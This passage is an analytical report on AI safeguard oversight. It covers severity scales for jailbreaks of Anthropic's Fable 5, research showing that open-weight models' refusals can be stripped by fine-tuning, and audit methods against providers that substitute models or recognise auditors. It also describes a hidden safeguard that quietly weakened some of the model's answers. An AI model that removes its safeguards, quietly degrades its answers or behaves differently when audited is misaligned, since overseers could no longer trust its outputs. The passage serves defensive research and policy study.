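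Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 can add much safety only if the technique gave access to something harder than Opus 4.8 can find, which would make the original finding more serious than Anthropic says. On the published evidence, it seems likelier that the technique gave access only to flaws that Opus 4.8 can find. In that case, the block adds little safety and inconveniences programmers, and the classifier's main purpose may have been to reassure the government.

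The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Retesting was the right response to a new classifier. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but neither the method nor the results have been published. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this.

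### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

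An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
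- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can score 0.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and may raise that level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Grounds for raising it include a serious new flaw in widely used software, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known weaknesses. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

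*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples, which mark the ends of the scale. The CJS-4 example is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The CJS-0 example is a prompt that produces a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software called Log4j that is built into many programs, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the same jailbreak can receive different scores at different times.

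Suppose that a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, and that no other tool or model could have found it then. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a great many servers before anyone else knew of the flaw. The assessor would then add the scores for breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Even if the technique worked only for this one flaw and so scored 0 for breadth, the assessor could raise the final level because the software was so widely used.

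Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak on a present-day model and gets the same answer. The flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker's capability gain is 0, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model behaved the same way both times, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The score below for the Amazon finding is an unofficial estimate inferred from Anthropic's published tests.

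| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested reproduced the exploit demonstration | 0, so scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, all in one kind of task | Above 0, if it counted |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards | Low or middling, if it counted |
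| Discoverability | The report was confidential at first, but the press described the technique within days | 0 at first, then the full score, if it counted |

None of the listed reasons for raising the level clearly applies. The flaws were already public or had been planted for the test, Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks, and nobody has publicly linked the technique to another weakness. CJS-0 is therefore the natural rating, which supports Anthropic's view that the suspension was disproportionate.

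The result depends almost entirely on the first row. If a test on harder code showed even a small capability gain from the technique, the other three scores would also count. Discoverability would have received the full score by mid-June, because news reports had described how the technique worked. A small change in one measurement could therefore raise the finding by more than one level, and so far only Anthropic has published that measurement.

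### Who does the scoring

Researchers submit jailbreaks to Anthropic for review, and Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds. The draft does not assign the scoring to an independent body. Anthropic has a financial interest in low scores for its own products, because a high score could lead to another suspension.

The floor rule offers some protection against this, because the company can't calculate a CJS-3 and then lower it to a CJS-1. But the rule applies only after someone has scored the axes. A developer that wanted a low rating could get one without breaking the rule by choosing an undemanding comparison, concluding that weaker models do just as well, and scoring the capability gain as 0.

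Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring flaws, and would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its author helped to found OWASP's own project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, so he has a stake too. Techzine is similarly wary of a company writing the rules for its whole industry just after having its own product suspended.

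The developer has a conflict of interest in scoring a jailbreak, but it has to be involved because it has the model without its safeguards, which an assessor needs to measure what the jailbreak adds. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process in which officials reproduce each reported jailbreak, test variations, try it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. This would separate the people who measure severity from those who profit from the result. Officials have their own reasons to exaggerate or play down a threat, though, so they would also need to publish as much of the evidence as they safely can.

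Even a score given honestly doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system with autonomous access to a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The software industry had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used the basic score alone to decide what to fix first, although it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Resilient Cyber reports that, for such reasons, the US cybersecurity agency stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS in 2026.

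### A baseline that moves

Measuring a jailbreak against the tools already available makes sense for estimating how much additional harm it could cause. An attacker who can get the same help from a free model gains little by jailbreaking Fable 5. But by this measure, a jailbreak of an Anthropic model becomes less severe whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

The capability gain from a jailbreak could shrink quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports on tests that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In a test of developing Chrome exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would have been a large capability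 gain in June, but by the end of September an assessor could argue that it added very little.

GLM-5.3's place in the baseline is debatable. Anyone may download it, but running it at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0% on the same tests, so the baseline depends heavily on whether GLM-5.3 counts as widely available.

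*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested four frontier models with the same attacks and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two with the weakest safeguards but none on the two with the strongest. If jailbroken rivals count towards the baseline, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for everyone. A company could then cite a competitor's poor safeguards as a reason not to fix its own.

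A score is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A later auditor who has both can rerun the comparison and see whether the jailbreak has become less dangerous or the assessor more lenient.

### From Anthropic's draft to an industry framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

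The framework closely resembles the CJS scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. CNAS had proposed a different set of axes in June, before Anthropic published its draft scale:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's CJS draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
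| Harm beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| Ease of obtaining the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long, multi-step tasks | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

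The Forum scores each of its axes from 0 to 3. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards, which testers can measure. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so it matters even more than in Anthropic's draft. The Forum adds that companies should still handle a jailbreak with a score of 0 through their ordinary security procedures.

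The baseline still changes, and the Forum's members include companies whose models the framework would rate. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scores before then. Regulators therefore still have no settled scale for assessing jailbreak reports.

### Oversight after release

Anthropic has adopted or promised several measures for jailbreaks that turn up after a release, and each supplies something that a test beforehand cannot.

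Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks. Once someone reports a technique, staff can search stored conversations for signs that an attacker has already used it, which a laboratory test can't show. When the directive arrived on 12 June, Fable 5 had been public for three days, so Anthropic should still have had nearly all of its customers' conversations. The results of such a search would have helped officials, but Anthropic did not mention any in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

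Retention requires customers to give up some confidentiality, which Anthropic acknowledges makes the policy expensive for the company. Thirty days is also too short if victims discover an attack months later. A provider could reduce that problem by keeping conversations linked to an open investigation for longer and deleting the rest on schedule. Because the provider holds the data, an outside auditor still needs access to it, or at least a way to check the provider's search of it.

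Anthropic has extended testing of Fable 5 beyond the people it invited by opening a reporting programme on HackerOne, where outside researchers submit security flaws, often for a bounty. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks, that many existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade reports by opaque criteria. The published CJS draft partly addresses the last problem. But if researchers cannot publish a finding that they believe the company has underrated, nobody outside the company can challenge the score.

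Anthropic has also promised to notify the government promptly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. Officials would then receive a report of the jailbreak along with the developer's attempt to reproduce it, instead of hearing about it first from another company. However, Anthropic first judges which jailbreaks are "significant". A finding that it rated CJS-0 might never reach the government, and on Anthropic's own evidence the Amazon finding would have received that rating.

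## Open models with their safeguards removed

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because its customers never held the weights. Developers of open-weight models give up that control when they release the weights. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested open models with their safeguards removed.

### The Financial Times test

The Financial Times itself removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a freely available tool and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprints the FT's report. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused to discuss, such as the lethal dose of a poison. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading a toxic gas through a crowded room, generated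 code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The FT did not report how long it took to modify Gemma 3.

Some retellings add claims to the FT's report. The law firm Akerman, for example, told its clients that the tool can strip "all safety protections" from open models and can do so on "a standard laptop", neither of which the FT claimed.

The FT published examples rather than success rates, and it did not say whether the answers were accurate. Toxicology references list lethal doses, so the model's answer about one is good evidence that it no longer refused such requests, but only weak evidence that it would be much use to a poisoner.

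The tool's creator told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. These are the creator's own figures, and they don't show what people use the altered models for, or how many people use them, since one person can download a model many times. The creator also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the FT that removing safeguards once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

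### Why a change to the weights can undo a safeguard

In pretraining, a language model learns facts and skills from an enormous body of text. Safety training comes later, uses far fewer examples and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It mostly leaves the earlier learning in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from an open model therefore only has to stop it from refusing.

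An experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance* supports this explanation. They took a model that knew some biology relevant to weapons and applied a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject. The defence quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The articles were unrelated to the biology, so the model must have had the knowledge all along.

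Researchers have also tried to make models forget dangerous subjects, a technique called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3. They at least partly reversed all eight within 16 steps of further training, each a small update to the model's weights. For six methods, a single step raised the model's score on a test of hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points.

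A company that hosts its own model can put a separate classifier in front of it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a classifier released with open weights offers little protection, because whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out.

### TamperBench

Papers that propose defences against this kind of tampering often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers test these defences, the best last several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the confusion to inconsistent testing and introduces a common set of tests.

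Researchers tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging version of the attack, as a determined attacker might. An automated judge then scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

An attack counted as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, an attack could succeed by producing a model that complied with every request but had little knowledge left. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on that test.

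All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 after tampering, including five versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. The best of those defences lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but few developers would release the defended model, because even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on the test of general ability, against about 0.45 for the ordinary version.

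In a preliminary test, larger models were no better at resisting the same attack. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 0.93, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

Further training on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a company that adapts an open model to its own business may weaken the safeguards without noticing. One defence did work against a much weaker attack of at most 64 training steps on mostly harmless data, cutting one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This defence could help a provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, because the provider can limit how long they train and on what data, but it can't impose those limits on someone who has downloaded the weights.

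The scores measure how readily a model gives detailed, convincing answers. Those answers can still be wrong, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the model would give an attacker competent help 90% of the time.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens to these defences if the attacker keeps training the model. They surveyed 15 defences and found two broad strategies. "Anchoring" tries to make training on harmful examples ineffective. "Self-destruction" lets that training work but tries to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

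The researchers built six of the defences into each of four models, then attacked every combination at three learning rates, which determine how far each step moves the weights. That made 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and in most of them harmfulness rose within the first third of the run. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

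A defence called VAA was a partial exception, keeping the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had cut Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the defence would survive a longer attack.

They attribute the pattern to the developer having to act first. The developer must choose a defence before release, usually by preparing for a simulated attack of limited size. The attacker then sees the released weights and decides how long to train, and can run 3,000 training steps against a model whose developer prepared for 1,000.

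O'Brien and colleagues based their defence on the idea that an attacker cannot recover knowledge a model never had. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. In the full filter, a keyword list flags suspicious documents and a small classifier decides which of them to drop. This filter used less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version relied on keywords alone and dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents.

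The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after pretraining, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the strongest result so far, but it has limits:

- The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Many attackers could afford to train for much longer.
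- The tests used questions about biology that stand in for dangerous knowledge, which is easier to measure than the ability to help make a weapon.
- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and no defence or combination of defences withstood that together with further training. An attacker who already has the right documents may not gain much from the model, though, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.
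- Filtering suits harms that depend on specialist knowledge. It would probably do little about the abuse stories that the FT obtained, because a model needs no rare facts to write them.

Ethayarajh also objected in the FT that a model trained without dangerous material may be unable to recognise malicious use. This matters less for an open model, since an attacker can remove that ability anyway.

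In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, as well as filtering it out, in a small model of one billion parameters. An attacker could still bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, but needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

| Safeguard | Models tested | Further training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (eight methods) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 16 steps or fewer | At least partly reversed for all eight |
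| Defences added before release (six) | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 3,375 steps | More harmful in all 72 runs, though one defence kept one model's score low |
| Filtered pretraining data | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps | Substantial resistance throughout |
| Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion parameters | Over 20 times the text needed after filtering alone | Medical knowledge back to the unfiltered level |

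The rows are only roughly comparable, because the defences in the second row aim to preserve refusals and the others aim to keep knowledge out of the model. Still, the difference between 16 steps and 10,000 is large enough to suggest that developers should intervene early. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining.

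According to the same paper, most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering, but its effect seems to depend on how thorough it is. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction.

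Thorough filtering is hard because someone has to label an enormous amount of text correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which developers steer dangerous knowledge into particular weights during training, then delete those weights before release.

### What the original audit still covers

If an auditor reported that Llama 3.3 refuses to discuss poisons, the finding might be true of the version Meta released but would be false of the FT's copy, whose safeguards were removed in ten minutes.

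Findings about a model's knowledge are more likely to hold for an altered copy than findings about its refusals. Most people who remove safeguards want to keep the model's abilities, so the copy will usually have about as much knowledge as the original. It may have more if someone has also trained it on new material.

A hash can show that a copy of a model differs from the original, but not how. A mismatch could mean that someone has removed the safeguards, trained the model to use Welsh or compressed it to run on a phone. The auditor would have to test that copy separately.

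Recalling an altered copy is harder still. A developer of open weights can delete the files from its own site, but copies on other people's computers keep working without contacting the developer. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which states that once weights are public, nobody can "implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". If the claim about Gemma 4 is true, Google would have had less than 90 minutes to recall the model before the first version without safeguards existed.

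A website cannot reliably block an altered model by its hash, because changing one number in the file produces a new hash. Comparing weights works better, because those of a lightly altered copy stay numerically close to the original's. An examiner with both files can often identify the original model and its developer, but not the person who altered it.

### Testing the model that an attacker would make

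If users can remove a model's refusals, a pre-release audit should test the model without them. Developers have apparently not always done this. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any such tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. Google told the FT that its open models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch, but did not say whether these cover altered versions. A person close to Meta told the FT that the company assesses its open models' capabilities and withholds any model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. A mitigation that the FT could remove in ten minutes should not count as sufficient for an open model.

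Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models in two ways.

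The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to maximise its skills in biology and hacking. They trained it on specialist biology questions while letting it search the web, and on 264 practice hacking challenges from security competitions.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web access.

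The hacking training achieved very little. The altered model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference between biology and hacking to refusals. The original gpt-oss had refused many biology questions but no hacking ones, so removing refusals helped only in biology. Its hacking failures came from ordinary weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

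OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. The study contributed to the decision to release.

This is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal test. Its main weakness is that it may have underestimated the attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fairly small set of training data, gave the model only simple tools and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also carried out the attack, set the threshold and made the release decision. An independent auditor would need the weights before release and a large budget to repeat the work. The assumed attacker's computing alone would cost more than an entire audit at the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues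 propose.

An audit's conclusions about an open-weight model also become less reliable over time. An auditor can retest a hosted model the next year, and the provider can withdraw it if the result is bad. With open weights, the auditor has to anticipate how attackers will use the model years later, with better tools and training methods than exist today.

The gpt-oss result is also weak evidence about newer models. In Anthropic's tests of September 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at developing browser exploits. A developer that repeated OpenAI's exercise on a model of that strength might well conclude that it should not release the model.

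### Weight changes as a test for hosted models

Auditors can also remove the safeguards from models whose weights will never leave the company. When an auditor searches for prompts that get past a safeguard, the worst answer they find is only a lower bound on how harmful the model's answers can be, because a prompt they did not try might produce a worse one. Changing the weights to remove the safeguard gives them another way to find out what the model can do.

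Che and colleagues made 65 models from Llama 3, with hazardous biology knowledge suppressed to varying degrees, and attacked each in 11 ways. Five attacks used prompts, and six changed the model's weights or internal signals. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the suppressed knowledge as the best prompt attack.

In a harder test, colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute attacked the models with private prompt techniques that the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning still did at least as well as these prompts on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor can therefore fine-tune a model to get a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might extract. Changing the weights also took less computation than the best prompt searches.

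Five exceptions in 65 mean that the estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. All the models also came from one small Llama model, and others may behave differently. The estimate can also be too high, since further training may teach a model something that no prompt could have drawn out. An auditor should use training examples that reveal what the model knows without supplying the answers.

This is a practical reason for the auditor of a service such as Fable 5 to ask for more than black-box access. The additional access would help the auditor establish how much the company's outer safeguards block.

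### Where oversight can still act

The decision to release an open model is the only point at which oversight covers every future copy. It is also the developer's last chance to prevent harm, so a mistake is permanent. Open models have tended to trail the best hosted ones by six to twelve months, according to O'Brien and colleagues, so an audit of today's leading hosted models gives developers a rough idea of what people will be able to download next year.

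The hardest part of deciding whether to release an open model is choosing what to compare it with. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little. This is a good argument for any single release, but if every developer relies on it, each can release a slightly more capable model than the last until open models are dangerous, even though no single release added much risk. Wallace and colleagues also warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

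Hosting sites can remove altered models, label them or make users identify themselves. GitHub, which hosts the tool that the FT used, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that could be used to develop malware, on the grounds that such code has educational value and benefits security researchers. This argument has some merit, since researchers need tampering tools to test defences. The case for hosting finished models without safeguards is weaker, because OpenAI and Zloczower et al. were both able to publish their results without releasing the models they had made.

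Taking a model down from a hosting site has limited effect because anyone determined can find it elsewhere. But Ethayarajh worries that removing safeguards no longer takes much skill or persistence, and people with little of either are the most likely to give up when the obvious download page disappears.

Commercial deployers are easier to supervise because they have premises, contracts and customers. Akerman suggests they ask whether they know which of their systems use open models, whether anything stops staff from altering the weights, and whether their contracts cover altered models from suppliers. A bank that runs an open model can compare its copy's hash with the one the developer published, and require an explanation for any difference. If the bank fine-tunes the model, it should test the safeguards again, given what TamperBench found about harmless data. These checks would catch an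 employee who swapped in a copy without safeguards, but not someone running one at home.

The person who removed a model's safeguards is the most obvious person to hold responsible, but is often the hardest to find. Anyone who posts an altered model leaves an account name, but altering a copy for private use may leave no trace outside that person's own computer. The model may also be misused by someone else in another country. Under EU guidance, a modifier takes on the duties of a model's provider only if the modification uses more than a set amount of computing power, and a ten-minute alteration would fall far below that threshold.

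The release decision deserves the most scrutiny of the four, because the other three work only on people who can be found. Hosting sites and deployers can still reduce the number of models in ordinary use that have had their safeguards removed, which is worth doing even if it doesn't stop a skilled attacker.

### What open release makes possible

O'Brien and colleagues credit open models with greater transparency, more research and less concentrated power. Much of the evidence in this section depends on the research that open models allow. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models with full access to the weights and publish results that embarrassed several large companies, without needing a confidentiality agreement. By contrast, the only published measurements of the Fable 5 jailbreak's severity came from Anthropic.

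Outside researchers also find weaknesses that the developer can fix in its next model, and their methods help auditors of hosted systems. If all models were closed, there would be fewer copies with their safeguards removed, but the public would know much less about how well any model's safeguards work.

Open weights also protect honest users from changes made by the developer. xAI could change Grok's instructions overnight, and outsiders could not confirm which version was running. A hospital that downloads an audited model and checks its hash can keep using that exact version for years.

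## When the auditor and the public may be using different models

Neither customers of a hosted model nor an auditor with black-box access can check the model's hash, as a hospital with a downloaded copy can. The provider can change the model after the audit, or give the auditor better answers than the public gets, and the auditor may have no way to tell.

Model substitution means serving users, or the auditor, a different model from the one named. Providers usually do this for money, since they can answer some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies documenting deceptive claims about models by companies that sell access to them. Researchers are also victims, since they may unknowingly base an analysis on a weaker model than the one named in their paper, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points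 out.

### Two systems that changed under their users

Facebook changed its algorithm without notice in 2020 while researchers were studying its effect on polarisation, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). Such a change can spoil a study even if nobody meant to mislead the researchers, because the results then describe a mixture of two algorithms and may not be true of either.

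Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that users could not see. To avoid speeding up the development of rival frontier models, Anthropic made Fable 5 less helpful with requests about such development, such as work on the systems used to train large language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card, the technical report published with the model. Anthropic estimated there that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

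Later accounts disagree about what those users received. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Reverses Fable 5's Hidden Safety Policy* (2026) describes a silent switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* correctly describes a plan to degrade the answers. In the original passage, Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" and listed three methods of weakening the answers: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, and fine-tuning a small number of weights.

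Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the same wording. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) also describes the first safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The confusion probably arose because the replacement does forward requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic announced the replacement on 11 June, after an outcry from researchers, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes its explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and interfere with fewer innocent requests. This is a real advantage, but it depends on people, including auditors, not knowing when the safeguard is active. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the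 system card, so a careful auditor would have known that some answers were weaker, but not which ones.

Even with the visible safeguard, Fable 5 behaves differently depending on how someone accesses it. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. Through the programming interface, which an auditor would normally use, the default is a refusal with a stated reason. Test scores can also mix the two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and Opus 4.8 finished them, so Fable 5's published score of 84.3% partly reflects Opus 4.8's work. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, scored 88%.

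### How many queries it takes

Suppose a provider alters a fraction p of its answers, and an auditor can always recognise an altered answer. Each query returns an unaltered answer with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, all n return unaltered answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the auditor finds at least one altered answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) queries, or roughly 3/p when p is small.

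| Share of answers altered | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 |

The last row uses Anthropic's estimate for the hidden safeguard. Ten thousand queries is affordable, but the formula assumes the auditor's queries resemble the public's. Fable 5's weakened answers were concentrated in one subject, so an auditor could have asked 10,000 questions about medicine and law without triggering the safeguard. An auditor who had read the system card and asked about training pipelines might have triggered it with the first query.

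The auditor may also fail to recognise an altered answer, because a weakened answer may just look mediocre. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of problems and a hidden safeguard cuts this to 70% on problems that trigger it. If every problem triggers the safeguard, the auditor needs about 290 answers with the safeguard and 290 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only 0.1% of the problems trigger it, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.99%, and the auditor needs about 250 million answers of each kind.

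### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider can often tell that a query comes from an auditor. The account name, payment details or a question copied from a well-known benchmark may reveal it. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars had software that recognised emissions tests.

If the provider recognises a fraction r of the auditor's queries and answers those properly, the auditor sees altered answers at a rate of p(1 − r). With p at 0.1% and r at 99%, the auditor needs 300,000 queries instead of 3,000 for the same chance of detection. If the provider recognises every query, the auditor sees no altered answers, however many queries it sends, so the chance of detection is zero.

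According to Godinot and colleagues' summary of a 2025 Reuters report, Meta did something close to this in Japan. The company has a searchable library of the advertisements it runs, which regulators use to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The deletions presumably protected some people, but the regulators' searches no longer showed how common scams were on the rest of the platform. Meta also avoided the cost of checking its advertisements systematically.

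An auditor can try to pass for an ordinary customer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that a provider cannot distinguish from normal traffic, so that the provider cannot pick them out and send them to a different model. But regulators usually announce their audits or conduct them in ways that are easy to detect.

### An audit that hides its questions

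Godinot and colleagues propose a way to audit a provider that knows about the audit. They assume that a regulator can require the provider to follow a set procedure, and that the provider is dishonest and would rather falsify some answers than fix its model.

The main example is a model that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor measures the demographic parity gap, the difference between the proportions of two groups that get a yes. The provider passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε.

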